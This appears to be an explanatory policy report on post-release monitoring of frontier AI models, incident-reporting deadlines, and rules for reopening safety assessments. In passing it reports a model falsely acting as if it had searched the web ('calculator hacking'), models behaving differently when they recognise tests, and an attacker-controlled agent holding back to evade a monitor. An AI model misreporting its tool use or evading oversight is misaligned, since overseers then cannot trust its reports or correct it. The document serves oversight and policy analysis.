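A developer can tighten its safeguards in response to growing misuse only if it notices the growth. *Post-market monitoring* means gathering information about a model's use and effects after release. In the earlier example, a safeguard was open 9% of the time because attackers took 40 days to find a bypass and the developer took four days to notice and repair it. If noticing the bypass took three of those four days, and better monitoring cut that to one, the safeguard would be open just under 5% of the time, even though it was no stronger.

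### What each source of warning can show

Developers that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commit to monitoring their riskiest models after release. Measure 3.5 gives eleven examples of how to do this. Signatories must consider the examples but don't have to use all of them.

| Where the information comes from | Examples in Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|
| The developer's own records | Privacy-preserving logs of inputs and outputs; records of broken use restrictions; monitoring of things outsiders can't see, such as hidden reasoning |
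| Users and other people affected | User feedback; anonymous reporting channels; incident forms; regular discussions with affected groups |
| Outside testers | Bug bounties; community-run tests and public leaderboards; support for independent research |
| Public traces | Watching software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for patterns of use |

Usage monitoring can reveal a new pattern of misuse within hours, but only on the developer's own service, so it misses copies of an open-weight model run elsewhere and any part of a project that an attacker carries out with another company's model. A fall in suspicious requests is also hard to interpret. Attackers may have given up, switched to a rival's model or learned to disguise what they want, and the developer's records could look the same in each case.

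A valid bug bounty report shows the developer that a bypass exists and how it works, but not how many attackers already know about it. A month without reports is only weak evidence that nobody has found a bypass, because someone who finds a valuable one may prefer to use or sell it.

Threat intelligence is information about attackers from sources such as criminal forums, malware and investigations of past attacks. It can show which models attackers prefer, which a developer can't learn from its own logs once those attackers have stopped using its model. But it mostly covers attackers who talk or make mistakes, so it may miss the most dangerous ones.

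Incident reports are the most direct evidence of harm, but for rare catastrophes they arrive too late. In the invented misuse example, faster discovery of bypasses raised the expected number of additional attacks from 0.02 a year to 0.2. Even at the higher rate, the chance of a year without one is 82% (e^−0.2). A developer that waited for an attack would probably go years without learning that the risk had risen tenfold. Near misses are more common, and under the Code, developers should include patterns of them in their incident reports.

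Outside researchers are the most likely to discover that a test was flawed from the start, because a developer that repeats its own test will repeat its mistakes. Under Measure 3.5 of the Code, developers give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, to its written reasoning if available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and can normally delay publication of findings by no more than 30 business days. The Code doesn't define an adequate number, and it doesn't require this access for a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model.

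None of the eleven examples involves testing rivals' models, although the Code suggests elsewhere that developers study what other models on the market can do. Testing rivals' models is the best way to find out whether attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so a developer that tested once a year could rely on an outdated comparison for months. The tests don't show how many attackers will switch, so the developer still needs threat intelligence.

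### How quickly developers must report an incident

The Code's reporting deadlines depend on the harm and run from when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the harm is enough to require a report.

| Harm | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
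| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

Developers have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, perhaps because a cyberattack is more likely to be still spreading. They then update the report at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and send a final version with an analysis of the causes within 60 days of resolving it.

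Three American states have laws with similar duties. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Amendments signed in March aligned New York's law with California's but left New York with a much shorter reporting deadline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The details below come from Counsel Stack's copy of SB 53's reporting section, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and, for California's penalties, National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

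| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after concluding that an incident occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Who receives the usual report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
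| Yearly anonymised summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

New York's "reasonable belief" wording could matter as much as the number of days allowed for reporting. Suppose a developer has strong evidence of an incident on Monday but takes three weeks to finish its investigation. In New York, its report is due on Thursday. In California, it might argue that it discovered the incident only when the investigation ended, and report two weeks after that.

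The laws in California and New York cover only a narrow group of "critical safety incidents". Stolen weights or a loss of control count if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but New York's law requires a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially higher catastrophic risk. A universal bypass that anyone could download wouldn't normally count until it had contributed to a disaster.

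Even the $6.3 billion Binance theft might not qualify, because damage from a cyberattack or theft counts only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, and the thieves seem to have directed the operation. The Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches has no such condition.

This gap has already mattered. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 didn't cover the OpenAI hack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, considers the omission a mistake. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself wants the law to "be amended to expand safeguards".

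California and New York may soon require more. In September, California's governor ordered agencies to draft recommendations on topics including wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The state published recommendations for new legislation on 18 November, including ongoing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). In New York, a bill called RAISE Act 2.0 would impose daily fines and require yearly outside audits (PYMNTS, *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*). Neither set of proposals is law yet.

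Other developers will learn little from incident reports, even if their own models have the same weakness. California and New York exempt these reports from public records laws, and CSET criticises the European Code for requiring only limited publication of developers' safety documents. There are good reasons to keep the details of a working attack secret, but a yearly anonymised total is too slow and too vague to warn anyone. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and argues that California must make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

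### Two ways to misread the numbers

Developers can also misread the information they do get. Suppose a developer sees no incidents in 3,000 uses of a model. If every use has the same independent chance *p* of causing an incident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

**(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.001**

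If 3,000 uses pass without an incident, the developer can be 95% confident that the incident rate is below about 0.1%, but only if the rate stayed constant. An attacker who adapts can change it suddenly. Suppose the first 2,900 uses carried no risk, and then someone published a bypass that gave each later use a 1% chance of causing an incident. There is a 37% chance that the last 100 uses would also pass without one, and the developer would then calculate the same 0.1% limit even though the true rate had risen to 1%.

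Counting only the last 100 uses would avoid this mistake, but the upper bound on the failure rate would then be about 3%. Old data make the estimate look precise but are less relevant than the scarce recent data. The developer can't use either to predict what will happen if someone publishes a bypass tomorrow.

The calculation also assumes that the developer notices every incident. If it notices only half of them, the bound doubles to 0.2%. And if the share it notices changes, it can get the direction of the trend wrong:

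| | Detections | Detection rate | Implied attempts | Attempts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 30 | 60% | 50 | 20 |
| Second quarter | 20 | 25% | 80 | 60 |

Attempts rose by 60% while detections fell by a third, and the number of undetected attempts tripled. A manager who saw only the detections might conclude that the safeguards were working better, and even cut the monitoring team.

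To avoid this, the developer has to estimate the detection rate separately. It can plant test cases by having its own testers make realistic misuse attempts without warning the people who review alerts. If the monitoring catches 50 of 200 planted attempts, the estimated detection rate is 25%, with a 95% range of roughly 19% to 31%. Twenty real detections would then imply about 65 to 105 real attempts, before allowing for random variation in the number of detections.

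Planted cases give a good estimate of the number of real attacks only if they resemble what attackers are doing now. If testers copy last year's attacks and the monitoring already recognises those, it may catch 60% of the planted cases but only 25% of the real ones. Out of 80 real attempts it would then catch 20, and the developer, assuming a 60% catch rate, would estimate that there had been 33. Testers need to keep inventing new ways to disguise the planted cases, and to use those found through threat intelligence and bug bounties.

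The developer can also compare two independent searches of the same records. If automated monitoring finds 20 attempts, a manual review finds 16, and 4 appear in both, monitoring caught 4 of the reviewers' 16, or 25%. That again implies about 80 attempts in all. But attempts that are easy to spot tend to turn up in both searches, which makes the detection rate look higher than it is.

### Forecasting misbehaviour and checking the forecast

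In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to forecast how often a model will misbehave and to check the forecast after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They started with real ChatGPT conversations from which OpenAI had removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and lying to the user about tool use. After release, the researchers ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations.

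The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the predictions before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. For earlier models, they worked backwards from existing records.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. In the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts also yielded a prediction, the simulation got the direction right 12 times and the prompts 7 times. The simulation's estimates of the rates were generally within a factor of two to five. But for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model. It was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including 8 of the 11 whose rates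 changed substantially.

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but there were 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated setting and the real ChatGPT. They estimate that the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold if the simulation had copied that setting perfectly.

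Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehaviour the researchers knew of in ChatGPT during the period. When they later simulated GPT-5.1's release, their automated search for unknown problems found it. This resembles a test with a single planted problem. At 95% confidence, one success out of one is compatible with a detection rate as low as 5%, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence that the search would find the next new problem.

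The simulation was much harder to tell apart from real use than traditional tests were. When asked to distinguish tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as for real ones (5.4%). It classified at least 98.9% of traditional tests correctly. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore be much less likely to pass a simulation.

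The method still can't foresee new kinds of use because, in Perdomo and colleagues' terms, it tests the new model on the cases that the old model attracted. The change in users' conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 caused fairly small errors, which is reassuring for routine updates. But it is weak evidence about a model with new tools or a dangerous new skill, which may attract people who had no reason to use its predecessor. The researchers warn against applying their results to these larger changes.

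The method is particularly limited for deliberate misuse. It simulates one reply, so it can't show an attacker learning from a refusal and trying again. The main study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from apps that use the models through the API. The method can also miss very rare failures. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including one.

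The check after release can still help a developer notice that use has changed. If a forecast turns out wrong, the developer can repeat the simulation with the new model's own conversations. Any error that disappears was caused by a change in what users ask, and the rest comes from the simulation. This also tests the assumption that the misbehaviour rate is constant. The researchers found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more during one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this.

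Outsiders can also use the method, but less accurately. With WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. A regulator or university could therefore roughly check a developer's forecast without seeing its users' conversations.

### Monitoring with the power to stop

Noticing a problem reduces harm only if someone can act on it. Singh's theorem about attackers who wait for certification assumed that nobody inspected the system afterwards or could withdraw its approval. He allowed both inspection and withdrawal in a further experiment.

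After each task, the monitor compares the record so far with the rate of violations expected without an attack, and with a range of higher rates. Once the evidence for a higher rate is strong enough, the monitor permanently stops the AI agent. The attacker knew this rule and could see the monitor's current reading.

| Average per deployment of 24 tasks, under attack | No monitoring | Monitoring with power to stop |
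|---|---|---|
| Violations | 12.00 | 3.81 |
| Tasks carried out | 24.00 | 12.21 |

The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 deployments under attack and raised no false alarms in 48 others where the attacker stayed inactive. Violations fell by 68%, but the agents did only about half of their work. Without monitoring, half of all tasks led to a violation. At that rate, the average of 12.21 tasks done with monitoring would have produced about 6.1 violations, so stopping early accounts for roughly 5.9 of the 8.2 violations avoided. The other 2.3 may reflect an attacker who held back to avoid setting off the alarm.

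Singh also proves a limit on what any attacker can achieve against this monitor. Over H tasks, where H is at least 8, the number of violations above the reference rate p₀ can't exceed

**√(½H × (ln(H/α) + ε)) + 1**

where α is the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm and ε is (1 − p₀)/(4p₀). With p₀ = 0.225 and α = 0.05, the limit is about 22 extra violations in 100 tasks and 257 in 10,000. A hundred times as many tasks allow only about twelve times as many extra violations. An attacker who could cause violations in 90% of tasks and faced no monitor would expect about 68 extra violations in 100 tasks and 6,750 in 10,000.

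If the same monitor could raise alarms but nobody could stop the agent, the attacker would have no reason to hold back, and the developer would just have a better record of the same 12 violations. The record could help the police or improve the next model, but it wouldn't protect anyone during this deployment. The developer of an open-weight model is in much the same position, since it can watch forums for signs of misuse but can't recall the copies.

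A developer that runs its own model can close one account or switch off one feature, which disrupts honest users much less than withdrawing the model. But Singh's limit wouldn't automatically apply, because someone with a closed account may open another. The limit also requires the monitor to detect every violation reliably and in time. A bank can quickly check whether money has moved, but an AI developer may never learn that one of its model's answers contributed to an attack a year later. The developer has to act on suspicious requests instead, and some of the people it stops will be innocent.

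## Rules for reopening a safety assessment

A developer can close a suspicious account within minutes, but redoing a safety assessment takes weeks and may produce an unwelcome answer, so it's easy to put off unless a rule sets the time. A *reassessment trigger* is an event or date that requires someone to reopen an assessment. A *validity condition* is a stated fact that must stay true for a safety finding to hold, for instance that no equally capable model without safeguards is available. If a developer writes down validity conditions but attaches no triggers to them, a condition can stop being true without anyone having to reopen the assessment.

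### What the European Code requires

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has the most detailed public rules for reopening a safety assessment. Developers that sign it write a Model Report for each of their riskiest models and give it to the European AI Office. Under Measure 7.2, the developer must use the report to justify its view that the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins it has allowed. It must also list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

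The developer decides how specific to make the conditions for reopening an assessment. Nobody could show that a condition such as "attackers become much more capable" had been met. An outsider could check whether "an open-weight model scores within five points of ours on these tasks", but only if they knew about the condition. The Code requires only limited publication of these reports, so the conditions may be visible only to the developer and the AI Office.

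Measure 7.6 requires the developer to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code lists five examples of such grounds. The illustrations in the right-hand column are invented.

| Ground for an update | What might cause it |
|---|---|
| A condition listed under Measure 7.2 has come true | Someone publishes a universal bypass |
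| The model's abilities, tendencies or tools have changed materially | The developer lets it spend longer on each answer |
| Its use, or the products built on it, have changed materially | Banks start to let it move money |
| A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one | A rival's agent breaks into another company's systems |
| The tests no longer reflect reality, much better tests exist, or the assessment is materially inaccurate for another reason | Researchers show that success on a laboratory test doesn't predict success in a laboratory |

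A developer that changes its model must finish the new assessment before the change reaches the market. If attackers or customers cause the problem, the developer has a "reasonable" time to finish, which the Code doesn't define in days. This gap is surprising because the Code sets a two-day deadline for reporting serious damage to critical infrastructure.

Developers must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and tools haven't changed since the last report, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to an accepted reference model. The first exception is reasonable if risk comes only from the model, but attackers may have learned a great deal in those six months while the model stayed the same. The developer would still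 have to update its report if it had grounds to think the justification had failed, but it would have no deadline for checking whether such grounds existed.

Between full assessments, Measure 1.2 calls for lighter tests at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies in advance. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, the number of people with access, or the tools the model can use. A worrying result can lead to a full assessment, in which the developer can reuse any part of the old one that is still appropriate.

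Measure 1.3 covers the safety framework, the document that describes a developer's methods for all its models. The developer must review it every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that the framework has become inadequate or that staff aren't following it. Such grounds exist, for example, if safeguards have become much less effective or are likely to. The review must consider how the company expects to develop and sell its models over the next 12 months. This is the only one of these duties that explicitly requires the developer to look ahead. The review can also find a fault in the developer's methods that an updated Model Report might just repeat with newer numbers.

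### Who enforces it

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect. Its AI Office can now demand documents, test models, and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission enforces the Act, not the Code. A company that ignores Measure 7.6 has broken a voluntary promise, but the Commission would still have to show that it failed in its legal duty to assess and reduce the risk. Following the Code also doesn't conclusively prove compliance with the Act.

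The AI Office also needs enough staff to notice when a report is out of date. In a 2025 statement reproduced with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who led the drafting said nobody at the Office was responsible for scanning frontier AI developments and considering what they meant for the Office. They wanted a foresight unit to do this, and supported a proposal to increase the AI safety unit to 100 people. The Office may have improved since then.

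The drafters also worried that the conditions the rules were written for would change. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Only a handful of models met that threshold when the Act passed, but the drafters cited estimates that hundreds would within a few years. They had written the Code for about 5 to 15 companies. They recommended reviewing it regularly, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases.

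### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models in public use on a date up to 30 days before publication. It also covers any internal models whose risks from misalignment or automated research are significantly greater than those Anthropic has already reported on.

The August report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, the longest gap allowed. If the next report took the full six months, readers would by then be relying on a description seven months old. That might be tolerable if AI progressed slowly, but if it is now progressing twice as fast as before, seven months bring as much change as fourteen used to.

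Anthropic once had a trigger that adjusted to the pace of AI progress. From October 2024, it reassessed its models whenever "effective compute", which combines computing power with the efficiency of the methods, had grown fourfold, or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Suppose effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, the example in Anthropic's policy. Fourfold growth then takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit comes first. At double the pace, or 81-fold a year, fourfold growth takes less than four months, and the reassessment automatically happens earlier. The schedule in Anthropic's current policy depends on the calendar.

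Anthropic also chose longer intervals in the 2024 version because it found that the previous three-month limit had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent testing over more thorough tests and better methods.

Anthropic must produce an analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also do so within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Both rules concern Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic decides when each applies.

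### How the August report aged

In the August report, Anthropic had to assess whether AI had doubled the speed of its progress, which would put it over its threshold for automated research. It told the public that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, the evaluation organisation, calculated from the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

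In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes their judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." The review therefore supported Anthropic's conclusion about the risk but cast some doubt on its public reassurance about the threshold.

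METR had much better evidence than other outsiders because it spent about 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR estimated the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. Without recent internal models, the estimate was about 1.7, so anyone who tracked only the released models would have thought the threshold was further away than it was.

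On 10 November, 88 days after publishing the report, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Even on the shortest schedule in its policy, the next Risk Report wasn't due for another four days.

### OpenAI, Google and the American rules

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework ties reassessment mainly to deployments. A new or updated deployment needs further evaluation if it has a plausible chance of reaching a dangerous capability level that existing safeguards don't cover. The rule also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further or releasing its weights. OpenAI also promised to review the framework at least once a year. By August 2026 it was rewriting the document, so these rules may change.

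Google DeepMind has used a similar approach. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it committed to assessing a new frontier model before its first external release, and to assessing later versions that had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. These assessments continue until the company retires the model or releases a more capable one. An earlier version of the framework also included a useful safety margin, with alert thresholds set low enough to flag a model that might become dangerous before the next round of tests. Google said it might test more often if progress was too fast for that margin.

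At both companies, a change to the product starts a reassessment much more reliably than a change in what other people do with it.

NIST, the American standards agency, asks for less. Its AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations plan continuous monitoring and periodic reviews, and decide how often to hold the reviews. The framework is voluntary and covers every kind of AI, so it could hardly set one interval for all of them. California's SB 53, which is binding, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year, describe the criteria that trigger updates, and publish material changes within 30 days with an explanation. A company could comply even if these criteria didn't mention attackers or rivals.

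### Linking each claim to something measurable

Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, propose continuously updating a safety case with partly automated software. They borrow two methods from self-driving cars. The first is to write the safety argument in a form that a computer can check, to make clear which claims depend on which. The second is to attach indicators, each with a limit, to the claims. If an indicator crosses its limit, the software flags the claim it supports and every conclusion that rests on that claim. They demonstrate the approach on a template for offensive cybersecurity.

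Here is an invented case with three claims:

| Claim | Indicator | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't carry out a full attack without expert help | Its best score with the newest public tools | 20% |
| The safeguards hold long enough for repairs | Expert hours needed to find a universal bypass | 5 hours |
| Attackers can't get equal help elsewhere | Best open-weight score on the same private tasks, compared with this model's | 90% |

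If a new open-weight model reaches 93%, the software flags the third claim and the overall conclusion, but not the first two claims. Staff can then review what has changed without repeating the whole assessment.

A rule that reopens the assessment whenever any indicator crosses its limit can produce false alarms. If a safety case has 20 indicators, each with an independent 2% chance of crossing its limit by accident in a given month, there is a 33% chance of at least one false alarm that month (1 − 0.98²⁰). To reduce that chance to 5%, the developer would have to cut each indicator's chance to about 0.26%, probably by loosening the limits, which would also delay the detection of real changes.

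The bigger difficulty is that nobody can attach an indicator to an assumption they haven't noticed. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the first version of the argument has to be right, especially for the most severe risks. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for example, the reviewers objected that the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report missed the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before it could fully automate it. An indicator that tracked only full automation would have stayed below its limit throughout the acceleration that METR later measured.

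A developer can guard against some of this with a *validity boundary*, a limit on what the conclusion applies to. The February report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic went beyond that limit about two months later, when it launched Mythos Preview in April. Nobody had to prove that the old argument failed for Mythos Preview, because the argument had never covered that model. A boundary can also include future models. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to later models within a specified scope. This saves work, but if the scope is too broad, the conclusion will cover new models that nobody has tested it on.

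An external review of Google DeepMind's safety case in April 2026 recommended both reassessment triggers and validity boundaries, which serve different purposes. A validity boundary based only on a company's own models works well when that company builds a better model, but has no effect when a rival builds one.

### One event under every rule

Suppose a developer has a well-guarded model, and a rival releases the weights of an equally capable one. In the misuse example, the release raised the expected number of additional successful attacks from 0.02 to 0.305 a year. Each rule applies to the first developer as follows.

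| Rule | Must it reassess? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| EU Measure 7.6, if the developer listed this event under Measure 7.2 | Yes | A listed condition has come true |
| EU Measure 7.6, if it didn't | Judgement | It must decide whether the release has materially undermined its justification |
| EU six-monthly update | Silent if the model is unchanged | The exception looks only at the model |
| EU Measure 1.3 | Judgement, then yes within a year | The yearly review must happen anyway |
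| Anthropic's off-cycle analysis | Silent | Both triggers concern its own models |
| Anthropic's regular Risk Report | Judgement, within three to six months | It must analyse the remaining risk from each threat, but compares itself with competitors only in some cases |
| OpenAI's and Google's deployment triggers | Silent | The developer hasn't changed its product |
| NIST's framework | Judgement | The organisation sets its own schedule |
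| SB 53's yearly review | Silent on the event | The review covers the framework, not this finding |
| A dynamic safety case | Yes, if it has the right indicator | The software flags the claim |

Only two of these clearly require a prompt response, and both depend on the developer having anticipated the event. Leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so a company that releases a model with strong hacking skills should expect an open-weight rival within the life of the assessment and has little excuse for leaving it off the list.

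A developer could also argue in good faith that its justification still holds, because the Code's test is whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable. In the example, the first model's contribution falls by three quarters as attackers leave for the rival, so a report covering one model at a time would show an improvement even though the total has risen fifteenfold.

That is partly appropriate, because the first developer can't recall the rival's weights, and if the rival offers its model in the EU, the Act requires the rival to assess it. But the first developer still has decisions to make. It may have restricted a similar model because nobody else could supply the skill, and that restriction may no longer help much. Attackers may now use the two models together, and defenders may need access sooner. The first developer might also be tempted to relax its safeguards under one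 of the clauses on competitors, which is a good reason to require a new assessment first.

### Fixed dates and event triggers

With a fixed date, someone eventually looks even if nobody has noticed a problem. With an event trigger, they look sooner, provided somebody sees the event. Suppose something undermines an assessment at a random time. If people notice it with probability *q*, reassess after *d* months when they do, and otherwise wait for a review that takes place every *T* months, the average delay is roughly

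**q × d + (1 − q) × T/2**

With a 70% chance of noticing an event, one month to respond and a review every six months, the average delay before reassessment is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 months. If the review is yearly instead, the average is 2.5 months. With six-monthly reviews alone, the average would be three months. With the event trigger alone, the delay would be one month in 70% of cases, but nothing would start a reassessment in the other 30%.

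The August Risk Report contains a good example of a problem that may not trigger any rule for reopening an assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the chats took place over eleven months, and that Anthropic also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. Writing the report may have uncovered the gap or only set a date for disclosing it, but either is useful. Thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, says he was at first sceptical of periodic reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming. He also says the reports give him another 186-page set of documents to read periodically.

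Industry objects that six-monthly reports are not risk-based, because they are due whether or not the danger has grown. The objection has some merit, since a report that only repeats the last one's conclusions under a new date protects nobody. A developer's best safety staff are also scarce, and Anthropic's experience with three-month intervals suggests that too many deadlines can make testing worse.

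The objection is weaker against the rule Europe actually adopted. The rule applies only to a company's most capable models, has three exceptions, and lets the developer keep any part of the old assessment that still fits. More importantly, calling a schedule risk-based assumes the company already knows whether the risk has changed, which is much of what the report is meant to find out.

The exception for unchanged models seems too broad. Developers could instead be required to report briefly every few months, even if a model has not changed, on whether each condition listed under Measure 7.2 still holds and how they checked. They would have to do a full reassessment only if a condition had failed. The brief report would take days, whereas a full reassessment takes weeks, and it would fit with the lighter tests that Measure 1.2 already requires. Developers would also find it hard to complete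 the report honestly without looking at what attackers and rivals had been doing.

### Who decides that a trigger has been met

Under nearly all these rules, the developer chooses the trigger, takes the measurement and interprets the result. Even people trying to be fair can be too optimistic at each step.

METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up in progress, with a range from 1.5 to 2.8, can't settle whether progress has doubled, so whether a company must act depends on the burden of proof. If other estimates have proportionally similar ranges, a company that must act as soon as it can't rule out a doubling would meet the trigger at a measured speed-up of about 1.36, where the top of the range reaches two. A company that need act only once it is confident of a doubling wouldn't meet it until about 2.5, where the bottom of the range reaches two. OpenAI used something like the first standard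 for Astra, when it tightened controls because it couldn't rule out a Critical level of ability. A company that wants to avoid argument should say in advance which standard it means.

Developers can also rewrite a trigger as they approach it. Anthropic revised its definition of this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, a week before the date its August report covered. The July version clarifies that the threshold isn't met if AI has made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace is steady or slowing. Anthropic has a respectable reason for this, which is that it wants to detect progress that feeds on itself. It also publishes a log of its changes and admits that the threshold has been difficult to define. But an outsider can't easily tell whether a change clarifies the threshold or conveniently delays reaching it. It would help if someone other than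 the company had to approve changes to a threshold it was close to reaching. Currently, Anthropic's board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Outside review helps to the extent that reviewers are free to examine the evidence and publish their findings. That freedom has varied a lot, even at one company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. They could still publish their highest-level conclusions and say that redacted evidence supported them.

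Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up could give other developers a roadmap. That danger is real, and such a roadmap would probably shrink the capability lag. But McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, one of the two people who normally make the final decision on a Risk Report. A government body or another cleared reviewer could read the evidence without publishing it, and that would address most of his concern.

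The external review that Anthropic must arrange for some reports on models over the automated-research threshold is stronger. Reviewers see the report with almost no redactions and can publish what they like, as long as they protect confidential information. But Anthropic decides whether a model is over the threshold, and so whether this requirement applies, even in borderline cases, where outside judgement would help most. Since April 2026, however, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request a review whatever the company has concluded.

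Developers have less control over the trigger in European law. A scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, and the Commission can then do its own evaluation of the model. The panel can send an alert even if the developer doesn't agree that anything has changed, but it has to learn about the problem first. For unreleased models or private usage records, it may have to rely on what the developer has reported.
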